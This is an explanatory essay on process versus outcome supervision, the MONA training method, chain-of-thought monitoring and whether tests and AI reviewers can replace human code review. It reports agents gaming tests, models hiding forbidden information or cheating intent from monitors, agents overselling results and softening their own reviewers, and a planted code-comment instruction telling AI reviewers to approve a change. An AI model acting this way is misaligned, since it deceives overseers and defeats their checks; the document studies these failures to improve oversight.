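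People also use "process supervision" for a safety aim. A developer may not want to reward a plan that nobody understood, even if the result looked excellent, because it may have looked excellent for the wrong reason.

The two aims can conflict. Scoring a step by how often it leads to success works for a developer who only wants better credit assignment, but it doesn't work for the safety aim because it also rewards steps that quietly set up a cheat.

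### Grading mathematics step by step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. The DeepMind models solved grade-school word problems, writing out their steps. One model learned from outcomes by generating 96 solutions to each problem, training on those that reached the right answer, and repeating the cycle. Another learned from process by imitating solutions that people had written.

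The researchers also trained graders, known as reward models, to choose the best of 96 solutions. An outcome grader learned to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer. A process grader learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake.

| How the model learned | How it chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
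|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From final answers | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From human solutions | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From human solutions | Process grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The type of supervision made little difference to the final answers but a large difference to the reasoning. One problem was to work out how many face masks someone uses in two days if they go out three times a day and change masks twice each time. The model trained on final answers correctly answered 12, but its reasoning included the claim that the person "goes out 6 face masks every day". The figures in the last column are rough, because the human raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.

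The outcome grader's predictions matched people's judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step was easier for it than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics bad steps seldom lead to right answers. On a software project, an agent can make a test pass by taking a very bad step, such as changing the test.

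In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more human labour. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers mostly showed them solutions with wrong answers that the current grader rated highly, since the grader must have scored at least one step in each incorrectly. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

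The process grader scores a solution by the probability that every step is correct, which it calculates by multiplying the probabilities for the individual steps. If it gives each of ten steps a 98% chance of being right, the solution scores 0.82. If it gives one of those steps only 30%, the score falls to 0.25.

The process grader chose among up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of the test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome grader and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. Because the two graders were trained on different solutions, the researchers also trained small graders of both kinds on identical solutions, using labels from the large process grader instead of from people. Process supervision gave better results at every amount of data.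 Lightman and colleagues think Uesato's group saw little difference in final answers because it had collected too few step labels.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claimed that the method improved performance and trained the model to produce reasoning that people endorse. The experiment supports the first claim much better than the second. The researchers trained only the graders and used them to pick from finished solutions. They deliberately did not use the graders to train the model that wrote the solutions, so they couldn't find out whether it would have learned to reason well or to write steps that the graders scored highly.

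### Why DeepSeek rewarded only answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had tried step graders and abandoned them. Its experimental model R1-Zero learned to reason without any human solutions. Its reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

For each question, the model made 16 attempts. The training method compared each attempt's reward r with the others:

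advantage = (r − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

Ignoring the reward for format, suppose four attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and twelve are wrong and get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes everything in the right attempts more likely, including any mistakes that didn't matter. This crude credit assignment worked very well over thousands of questions, and R1-Zero's score on a competition for strong American school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

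*DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons against step graders. First, in general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. Second, intermediate steps are hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, a model trained against a learned grader will find ways to exploit it, and retraining the grader takes computing power and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek adds that its own failure with step graders doesn't prove the approach can't work. It also says they are good at ranking finished answers, which is how Lightman's group had used them.

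DeepSeek also left the reasoning alone because it suspected that human examples keep a model from finding "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". With this freedom, R1-Zero produced reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the reasoning more readable but the model slightly worse. This is a small example of the legibility tax that Kirchner and colleagues measured.

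Large AI companies publish little about their current training, but rewards for results clearly remain important. Anthropic's reports on its recent models, for example, describe coding environments that reward a model when its work passes. Research on step graders also continues. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports that this research still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is right. The paper extends step grading to answering questions from retrieved documents. Some newer graders write out their reasons before scoring a step, so they also identify the error.

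Researchers have begun to build step graders for agents too. It is hard to say whether opening a particular file was correct, so researchers have to estimate an action's worth from eventual outcomes, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains. A developer might let an agent continue 20 times from the point just after an action and score the action 0.6 if 12 of the runs succeed. This serves the credit aim well but gives up the safety aim, because an action that makes cheating easier will also raise the success rate.

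### The argument that judging steps is safer

Lightman's group credits part of the safety case to Stuhlmüller and Byun, who argued in 2022 that developers should supervise process wherever they can. Their argument has roughly four premises:

1. On long and important tasks, people can't measure the outcome they really want, so they reward something that stands in for it.
2. As AI systems become more capable, they will find ways to raise that measure without producing the outcome, and some of these ways will be easier than doing the job.
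3. If people reward each step because they understand why it is the right thing to do, a system gains nothing by corrupting the measure of the outcome.
4. People can break long tasks into short steps that they understand, perhaps with AI helping to choose the steps.

If all four hold, a system made of such steps should be safe because of how people built it, so they don't have to catch it misbehaving. It could also help with tasks such as long-term policy, where outcomes arrive too late to train on.

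The first two premises have held up well, given how many agents have cheated on tests meant to measure software quality. The third is right about the outcome measure, but a system can still gain by fooling whoever judges the steps. The fourth is the most doubtful for large projects. Basecamp's designers approved features that each seemed reasonable but together damaged the program, and a developer who rewarded an agent for each of those steps would have trained it to do the same again.

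Companies also have a commercial incentive to train agents on what they deliver. Running an engineer's code is one of the best ways to judge it, so a company that doesn't train its agents on the results gives up a lot of information. Once a company can measure overall success, it can nearly always raise the system's score by training the whole system on that measure, but the parts then gradually stop having roles that people understand.

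### Rewarding a step without its consequences

Adding rewards for steps does not by itself achieve the safety aim. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose each action for the sake of all the rewards that follow:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Because they still count, an agent can gain reward by taking an early step that makes a later one easy to pass, even if people grade both.

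Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The model learns to choose each action only for this reward:

immediate result of the action + overseer's approval of the action

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what happens next. Later rewards don't count. An agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

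In the Google DeepMind researchers' main experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. An AI judge scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. For example, if the problem asks whether a triangle has two equal sides, all ten tests could use triangles that do. Every test would be correct, but a program that always answers "true" would pass them all.

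The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program. If the model writes varied tests and its program passes 60% of them, it earns 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. If it writes one-sided tests and the trivial program passes them all, it earns 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the full sum, so it favours one-sided tests. Under MONA that step earns 0.1 either way, so the model has no incentive to write one-sided tests.

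Models trained with MONA scored higher on good hidden tests than models with ordinary training, which did badly on those tests despite scoring better on the tests they wrote themselves. Both groups had the same judge and rewards, and both tried the cheat during training. The setting was artificial, though, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had something left to learn. They believe this affected the training in subtle ways.

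In the second test, a model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the made-up data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Models with ordinary training rarely triggered the monitor, but they scored higher than they could have without knowing the nationality, because they had learned to hide it in the tone of the text. For example, they described a Welsh teacher's finances as healthy, but wrote that the same finances needed "careful consideration" when the teacher was English. Models trained with MONA reached about the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect their decisions.

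The third test was a simple grid game in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent had to look several steps ahead to do well, but they could still find a horizon long enough for that and too short for the cheat.

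MONA has no effect on a cheat that needs only one step. An agent could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, and the overseer would have to catch that in the code. The agent also has a reason to make an action look more useful than it is. Farquhar and colleagues hope that people will find it easier to detect tricks within one step than tricks spread over many.

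The protection also disappears if the approval depends on outcomes. In one version of the loan test, a second model, which was no longer being trained, made the decision, and its success served as the approval for the rewritten text. The model that wrote the text soon learned to pass on the nationality again. Scoring an agent's action by letting the agent continue from there 20 times would have the same weakness.

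### Penalising bad reasoning

A more obvious approach is to read a model's reasoning during training and penalise it for planning to cheat. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2025 with a reasoning model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a program exit before the tests could fail. The model often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat, so another model could easily spot the plan.

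When the researchers made that monitor's verdict part of the reward, the penalty prevented some of the cheating. But with enough training, the model learned to leave its intentions out of its reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate, and the monitor could no longer detect the cheating. *VeriGate* (2026), citing this work, warns that models trained directly against step graders exploit the graders' flaws without reasoning any better.

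An accident in the loan test suggests that the reward for the final decision was enough to teach the model to hide nationality in the tone of its text, even without a penalty for mentioning it. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid it, probably because it tended not to mention nationality even before training.

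Both experiments are evidence against using the same monitor to detect cheating and to train agents not to cheat. If developers keep the monitor out of the reward, it is more likely to keep working, but they then need another way to stop the cheating it detects.

### Training that teaches parallel work

Rewards for results can also make an agent's methods less human. The agents that wrote the C compiler worked in parallel because Carlini's scaffold started sixteen loops, a number someone can change in a minute. But a model can also learn during training to divide up its own work, and the habit is then part of the model.

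Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the best-documented case. Moonshot says the model can direct up to 100 sub-agents through as many as 1,500 tool calls. Nobody defines the sub-agents or the workflow in advance. The technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the training method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. This method trains the orchestrator, the agent that splits up the task and starts the others.

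Suppose a task takes one agent 60 steps. An orchestrator could instead spend 5 steps dividing it into four equal parts, which four sub-agents then complete at the same time, in 15 steps each. The work is finished after 20 steps. If faster success earns a higher reward, training will favour dividing the task, even if no human example shows this.

A careless reward would also teach an orchestrator to start sub-agents it doesn't need. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) explains that Moonshot guards against this by counting critical steps, which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If one sub-agent does all the real work in 60 steps while nine others do trivial jobs, the count is still above 60, so the orchestrator gains nothing from starting the other nine.

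Moonshot hasn't published enough for others to reproduce the training. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can both run several agents, but public documents don't show whether the companies used reinforcement learning to train them to do so. Small teams can use the technique too. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trained a small model to imitate 4,470 examples, then used reinforcement learning on 3,742 mathematics problems to teach it to direct other models, with up to four calls at once.

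More agents don't necessarily save more time. In *SwarmBench* (2026), K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. The time saved depended on whether the orchestrator avoided waiting and repeating work. Kimi reports that K2.5's sub-agents make it up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. The user may therefore have to keep track of up to 100 sub-agents to get results at most 4.5 times faster. A reward for speed and success doesn't account for that burden, so a developer who cares about it has to add it to the reward or limit the number of agents.

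### What counts as a step when 100 copies work at once?

To use MONA, someone has to divide the work into steps and judge each one. Farquhar's group recommends making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, provided the agent couldn't do unacceptable harm within it.

On a project like the compiler, it might be better for a person to review one change to the shared code at a time, together with the agent's explanation of why the project needs it, than to review single commands or whole sessions. A single command is easy to read but means little by itself, and there are far too many of them. A whole session has a purpose but would take hours to read.

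The judging happens during training, so it doesn't have to keep up with live work. People and AI judges can spend a week on an example that took an agent an hour, and the trained agent then works without them. This makes the effort of judging more manageable, although the training examples still have to resemble the large projects that developers will give the agents.

Parallel work also lets one copy set up a cheat for another. One copy might replace the 2019 invoice in a test with a newer one, and another copy's program would then pass. Training that rewards the whole team when the tests pass would reward the first copy for that change. But if each copy is rewarded only for the approval of its own change, the first copy gains nothing from the second one's success. In theory, then, MONA should work for teams as long as training includes no team reward.

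Farquhar's group tried to test whether MONA prevents collusion between two agents that bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents did explore ways to collude, such as opening with a bid of 0.0001 to signal that they could afford to pay more, but they never consistently colluded. As a result, there was no cheating for MONA to prevent, and the method remains untested on teams of agents.

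Restarts pose a different problem because the scaffold usually triggers them, so the model makes no choice that anyone could reward. Whoever wrote the scaffold has in effect approved every restart in advance. The note that one session leaves for the next does need judging.

The loan test closely resembles such a handover, because the second step could see only what the first had written. Ordinary training taught the model to hide forbidden information in that text, in a form that a monitor looking for it missed. An agent trained on the success of whole projects might similarly learn to write notes that help the next session pass a weak test without stating that the test is weak. MONA would reward a note only if the overseer could see why the next session needed it.

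Training an agent on how it works doesn't control which of its finished attempts gets used. A scaffold that retries until an attempt passes selects by outcome, even if the agent was never rewarded for outcomes. To get the full benefit of process supervision, a developer would therefore also have to judge how the selected attempt was produced.

### Move 37

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to leading players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An expert judging the move in advance would have rated it poorly, so an AlphaGo trained on expert approval would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar's group uses the move to show how MONA could limit an agent's performance.

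AlphaGo could safely learn moves that surprised experts because the rules of Go define winning perfectly, but most projects have flawed measures of success. If an agent does something that no expert understands and the score goes up, an overseer can't tell whether it found a better method or a flaw in the measure.

The overseer can then reject every step that people can't judge, but this gives up whatever the agent could do better than people. If the overseer instead approves such steps because they seem to work, the reward depends on outcomes again, which removes the protection.

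Which option is worse depends on the stakes. Suppose that 90 of 100 unfamiliar strategies are real improvements worth 1 unit each, and 10 are hidden failures. If each failure does 5 units of harm, approving all 100 strategies produces a net gain of 40 units. If each does 20 units of harm, it produces a net loss of 110. In practice, nobody knows these numbers for strategies they don't understand. A company might reasonably accept a strange but successful idea for the layout of a web page, but it probably shouldn't for a program that controls payments.

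The dilemma arguably affects fewer strategies than it first appears to, because people can recognise good ideas that they could never have had. The overseer in MONA has to see why a step would help, but doesn't need to know how to finish the task. For example, the researchers who supervised nine copies of Claude could follow methods they called alien. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, with ideal training, an agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval it is trained on accurately forecasts how well that expert would do from each point onwards. The agent can always pick the step that puts the expert in the best position, even if the expert might have missed it. So an agent limited to understandable steps can still be better than people at the whole task, though perhaps not as good as an agent without that limit.

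AI could help people judge a wider range of steps. The agent could explain each step before the overseer judges it, or other models could generate arguments for and against it. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues expected that process supervision would need such help to compete with outcome-based training, since few people know enough to judge every step in, say, the layout of a computer chip.

This help adds a risk, because the overseer now has to trust the helper. Suppose the overseer in the loan test asks a stronger model to predict how useful each rewritten application will be. The stronger model might detect the nationality hidden in the tone, correctly predict a good decision, and return a high value without giving the reason. The overseer would then reward the trick that MONA is meant to prevent. Asking for reasons too might help, but an agent that has to explain its steps can also learn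 to write persuasive explanations.

Developers can also choose the type of supervision to suit the task. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome supervision where a reliable and complete measure exists and process supervision elsewhere. A proof that Lean accepts is sound however strange the agent's route to it, so there is little reason to forbid unfamiliar methods in mathematics. No comparable measure exists for a research agent that chooses its own experiments, so the case for judging its steps is much stronger. Large software projects fall in between because they have good tests for some requirements and none for others.

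Farquhar's group did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect most cheating and correct it before it did serious harm, so MONA was not worth the loss of performance. That judgement depended on effective monitoring, and by December 2026 AISI had found that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening.

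## Can tests, coding rules and AI reviewers replace human reading?

An agent's work needs checking before people rely on it, no matter how developers trained the agent. In software, a colleague has traditionally read each change before it became part of the program. Agents now write more code than colleagues can read, so some engineers want to stop requiring this review and leave most of the checking to machines.

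### The case for ending compulsory review

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that agents can meet all the goals earlier research identified for code review faster and more cheaply than people. These goals are finding defects, enforcing style, passing on knowledge, and keeping a team aware of how its program is changing. An agent can check every change against the full test suite and the program's history, rewrite code that breaks the team's conventions, and explain a change whenever someone asks. Developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15% of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for useful comments.

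Monperrus also thinks that compulsory human review of agents' code gives only an appearance of assurance. The code looks right and passes its tests, and finding a subtle error would take more effort than most reviewers are able to give. They approve it, and everyone else assumes that somebody has checked. Monperrus would have an independent agent review the code, with people stepping in when that agent's confidence is low. People would still approve high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. Despite its title, the paper proposes ending compulsory human review only for routine changes.

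The point about false assurance is the strongest part of the argument. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command, and reverts didn't rise at the company where human review declined. This shows that human review is weak, but it doesn't show that agents review code better. Monperrus presents no new data and relies heavily on agents' scores on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. Agents score by writing repairs that pass a project's tests, which is a different task from finding faults in someone else's code. The best-known version of the benchmark has also lost much of its value. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended replacing it because of growing contamination, meaning that models may have seen the problems or solutions in training.

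Monperrus cites research in which AI review comments were about as good as those of trained human reviewers. But the paper also cites evidence that human reviewers rarely catch deep errors, so matching them is a low standard.

The defined goals may also miss some purposes of review. Fowler (2026), who writes about software design, agrees in *Fragments* that review shouldn't be thought of as a way to catch bugs. He values it for steering a program in a good direction and for bringing several people's perspectives to the product. An agent can explain a change, but the team may not read the explanation. Monperrus accepts that teams could lose informal conversations and suggests replacing them with pair programming and mentoring.

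Monperrus argues that architecture belongs in design documents and dedicated reviews, because people who review single changes mostly notice surface problems. That would work for decisions that people recognise as architectural. But the designers at Basecamp damaged the architecture just by adding features, without anyone deciding to change it.

### What passing tests leaves out

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared how often an AI agent's code passed tests with how often it was fit to merge. The agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now a very old model, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the developers' tests, which it hadn't seen, 38% of the time. The researchers then read 15 of its changes and judged that none could be merged as it was.

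Four of those 15 changes had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other problems with code quality. One also got the core function wrong. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each one fit to merge, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

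Software could have caught some of these problems, since tools that check formatting and types are common and a missing test is easy to detect. METR also used a basic scaffold and chose projects with very high standards. METR's result is good evidence that the tests covered only part of what the projects required, but weak evidence that automatic checks could never cover the rest.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) was a larger follow-up that used real maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes by AI models and 47 by people, without being told which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had merged all of them. After METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would still have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some of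 the rejected changes were just badly written, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer normally would.

If maintainers approve only 68% of the changes that their own projects once accepted, human review is also a rather inconsistent check.

Newer models still fall short of maintainers' standards. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, scores solutions against criteria that maintainers wrote for what they would accept. A solution that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and the others get a weighted score. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These percentages are not the shares of changes that maintainers would merge. Both models scored over 50% on the previous version, which had smaller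 tasks.

The benchmark also shows that people can turn much of a maintainer's judgement into explicit criteria, though Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* puts the work at 40 hours per task. A benchmark can reuse those criteria to test many models, but a firm that needs to check a change only once would do better to have someone read it.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests for one particular change, which may then reject a different but equally good solution. Other tests reveal almost nothing about the change they come with. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make programs more efficient. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. Such tests may guard against new bugs, but they can't show that the fix worked. Of 30 merged fixes, nine either brought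 no significant improvement or made performance worse.

The projects accepted all of these fixes despite whatever review they had done. A simple automatic check might have done better by running the new tests on the old code and flagging any change whose tests all passed.

### What experts noticed in the C compiler

The agents' C compiler passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, so it is a good case for studying what tests miss. Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, reviewed the published code, history and design documents of the agents' compiler. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026), he calls it a milestone and a competent textbook implementation, like the early work of a strong undergraduate team.

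However, several design choices suggested to Lattner that the agents had aimed to pass the tests rather than build a general compiler. For example, C programs use files called system headers, which describe the functions the computer provides. The agents had written into the compiler itself only what their tests needed from these files. Lattner considered this the most serious flaw, because a program that needs anything else may not compile. The compiler's reported bugs seemed to confirm that it worked poorly on programs outside its tests.

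The Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found a different gap by testing the compiler on examples from a book on C. The compiler handled rare features well but accepted many programs that it should have rejected, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole data structure. Programmers rely on compilers to point out such mistakes. The blog attributes the flaw to training on published code, which has usually compiled successfully and so contains few of these errors. The tests probably contributed too, because building valid programs such as SQLite or the Linux kernel can't reveal this flaw.

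These experts didn't need to read all 100,000 lines, and their expertise seems to have mattered more than complete reading. Lattner knew from experience where compilers tend to go wrong, and The Shape of Code relied largely on running well-chosen examples. Once an expert has described a flaw, agents can turn it into a test, such as a collection of invalid programs that the compiler must reject. Carlini wanted nearly perfect tests, and an expert might have identified the missing ones in a few days early in the project.

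### Rules that software enforces

Tests check what a program does, while coding rules limit how agents may write it. The shop could forbid storing money as binary fractions, or require all tax rounding to go through one function. The second rule would prevent the twelve separate rounding functions that no reviewer had reason to object to. If software rejects any code that breaks a rule, the agent doesn't have to remember the rule after a restart.

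*Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) tested whether such rules also make flaws easier to find. It used two versions of a 500-line program that behaved identically. The constrained version had strict rules about data types, separated code that only calculates from code that affects anything else, and stated each part's requirements beside the code. The unconstrained version had looser rules and kept its requirements in a separate file.

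Winninger planted the same 11 flaws in both versions, none of which showed up in the program's ordinary tests. A small model, Gemma 4 e4b, then reviewed one function at a time and answered several narrow questions about it, such as whether the code matched its description. In two of the four setups, the model also received a documentation tool's summary of the surrounding code and the other parts that the function used.

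| Setup | Flaws found, out of 11 | Recall | Reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, no tool | 6 | 54.5% | 100% |
| Unconstrained, with tool | 9 | 81.8% | 100% |
| Constrained, no tool | 9 | 81.8% | 88.9% |
| Constrained, with tool | 10 | 90.9% | 95.7% |

One planted flaw was a function that calculated results for each category correctly only if the records were already sorted by category. The tests passed because the test data happened to be sorted. In the constrained version, a line just above the code required the function to accept records in any order, and the reviewer noticed the contradiction, but it missed the flaw when it couldn't see that line.

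All three extra flaws that the reviewer found through the constraints alone broke written requirements of this kind, so much of the benefit may have come from showing the reviewer the requirements, and less from the rules that software enforced. A reviewer of the invoicing program could use the same method to check that old invoices stay readable, but only if someone had written that requirement.

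The rise from 54.5% to 90.9% represents only four more flaws found in one artificial program, and Winninger calls the experiment preliminary. The results also depended heavily on how the model reviewed the code. In an earlier trial, where it reviewed each function in a single pass, it found four of the eight flaws with both the constraints and the tool, and five with neither. When given more to read, it tended to report the first problem it noticed and stop.

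### Reviewers that believe the write-up

Greenblatt relied heavily on AI reviewers in long projects and found them useful. A separate copy of the model, told to be critical and to distrust existing descriptions, gave a reasonable picture of fairly simple work. Reviewers also often criticized agents for greatly overselling their results.

On harder projects, the agents' write-ups swayed the reviewers. Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research reports that reviewers accepted failed work as successful, occasionally even when told to look for the exact kind of cheating the agent had done. They were much more likely to miss cheating when nobody had told them to look for it. Agents that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. When a reviewer objected that something was missing, the agent might call it future work or blame a time limit that didn't exist,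 and reviewers often accepted the excuse.

The wording of a request can matter too. One agent showed Greenblatt a sample of badly flawed data without comment, but immediately pointed out the flaw when asked whether there were any issues.

Reviewers' ratings could also be a poor guide to progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. This is especially risky if a scaffold uses a reviewer to pick the best of several attempts. Suppose ten agents try to make the shop's program open old invoices. If nine report honestly that they only partly succeeded, and one swaps the invoice in the test and reports success, a reviewer that trusts the reports will choose the one that cheated.

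Greenblatt doesn't give error rates for the reviewers, but some precautions follow fairly directly from these impressions. The scaffold, not the agent, should start the reviewer and write its instructions. The reviewer should get the original request, the code and any changes to the tests, but not the agent's account of its success. It should also get a list of known ways to cheat. The list won't include new tricks, and the agents in Anthropic's automated research experiment kept finding them.

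### How much do more reviewers help?

Monperrus suggests having several agents review each change and accepting it only if they all approve it. As with human reviewers, the benefit depends on how much their errors differ. Three agents that each miss 20% of faults would together miss 0.8% (0.2³) if their errors were independent, but 20% if they all missed the same faults.

Real reviewers probably share some of their errors. Suppose that 10% of faults are invisible to all three, and that each reviewer misses one in nine of the others independently. Each still misses 20% overall (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9). Together they miss about 10.1%:

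0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101

Even a hundred reviewers of this kind would miss the same 10%, so a firm would gain more by adding reviewers with different blind spots.

Monperrus recommends combining different models and instructions, and using specialised models for security. That should help, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same published code, and one persuasive write-up may convince them all. An attacker could also hide an instruction in a code comment that tells AI reviewers to approve the change. Monperrus acknowledges that there is no complete defence against this and that human reviewers don't have the same weakness.

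Giving reviewers different evidence may make them more independent. One could read the code without the write-up, another could run the program without seeing the code, and a third could compare the old and new tests. A firm could measure how much this helps by planting known faults. If each reviewer misses 20% of the faults and all three miss the same 9%, their errors aren't independent, because independent reviewers would all miss only about 0.8%.

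Requiring all reviewers to agree also causes more false alarms. If each of three reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes, and these errors are independent, at least one will object to about 14% of them (1 − 0.95³). A person has to settle these disputes, or the agents will settle them among themselves, and Greenblatt found reviewers too willing to accept excuses.

### Control without reading the code

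When compilers began to produce machine instructions in the 1950s, programmers gradually stopped checking those instructions by hand. Ferris and Bonilla point out that programmers came to rely on standard test suites, randomly generated tests and mathematical proofs instead. The comparison with agents has limits, because a compiler translates exact instructions, while an agent has to work out what someone meant and may change its own tests.

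In one study, the operator of a healthcare platform couldn't have reviewed its code properly even with plenty of time, because she lacked the training. She kept control mainly over decisions with lasting effects. She approved or revised the agent's plan before it wrote a feature, tried the finished feature in a private copy of the platform, and decided whether it went live. The agents couldn't reach the practice's real data, regardless of their instructions.

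This worked well for things she could see, such as a page or a workflow. She couldn't see whether a backup was usable, and in areas like this the automatic checks themselves failed. Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 10 of 100 checks had stopped running and 88 of the other 90 had passed, such a report would show a pass rate of about 98% instead of 88%.

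In the most serious incident, a monitor mistook a legitimate long-running job for a failure. It was allowed to make repairs on its own, so it repeatedly tried to fix the job, which disrupted the platform. A monitor that could only raise an alarm would have done much less harm.

"I don't trust a test just because it passes," the operator told the researchers. As part of her workflow, she deliberately recreated a failure to see whether the test for it would fail. An overseer can ask for this without understanding the code. For instance, the shop's owner could have an agent break the function that opens old invoices and then check that the tests fail.

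Ferris and Bonilla also compared the platform's checks with four outside security sources that nobody had consulted when creating the checks. The checks covered 69 of 84 items (82%). This is encouraging, but it shows only that the checks existed, and the models may have learned these public standards in training.

The study draws on two interviews with the operator and six months of project records. She had helped create both the platform and its safeguards, so she may have judged them generously, though the researchers compared her account with the records where they could. A single case can show that someone without programming skills can keep real control over important decisions, and it can reveal ways checks can fail that others should look for. It can't show how often such failures occur or whether the platform had fewer faults than it would have had with human code review. The researchers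 didn't assess the platform's security or its compliance with health-privacy law.

### Where human judgement goes

Addy Osmani, a software engineer, sees a similar shift in ordinary software development. In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates* (2026), he argues that people should spend most of their attention at the start and end of the process. Before the work starts, they decide what the program is for, how it should be structured and what standard it has to meet. Afterwards, they decide which evidence to trust, whether the remaining risks are acceptable and who is responsible for the result.

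In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani wants people to keep reading some code. Osmani calls a system "dark" if it releases code that only machines have checked. Osmani runs a "lights-on" version, in which people read code where automatic checks are weak, where quality is partly a matter of taste, or where a mistake could do serious harm. Payments and logins deserve more attention than page layout.

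Automatic checks take time as well. When Osmani had agents add features to a small film app, one feature passed without any rejections in 7 minutes. Another took 56 minutes, with two rejections and a decision by a person. Some of the checks found real problems, while others added little except delay. Osmani estimates that tasks can take two to four times as long with thorough checks, retries and human review. At four times as long, a two-week project like the C compiler would take eight weeks, still far less than the 500 working days estimated earlier for a human engineer.

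A more serious difficulty is that people need to understand a program to make good decisions about what to ask for and whether the result is right. Osmani once merged a feature for marking favourites after it passed its tests and seemed to work in a browser. A few days later, Osmani wanted to change what tapping the icon did, but couldn't explain how the feature worked and had to trace it step by step. Reading the code before merging would have taken some of that time anyway, and many features never need another look. But Osmani knew the rest of the program, and an owner who had read none of it would have found it much harder to tell an agent what to change or to judge the new version.

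The shop could have a programmer read the few hundred lines that store money, calculate tax and open old invoices, and leave most of the rest to tests, rules and AI reviewers. Reading those lines would take an hour or two at the manager's pace. The programmer would first have to find them, which is easy if one function handles all the rounding and difficult if twelve functions do.
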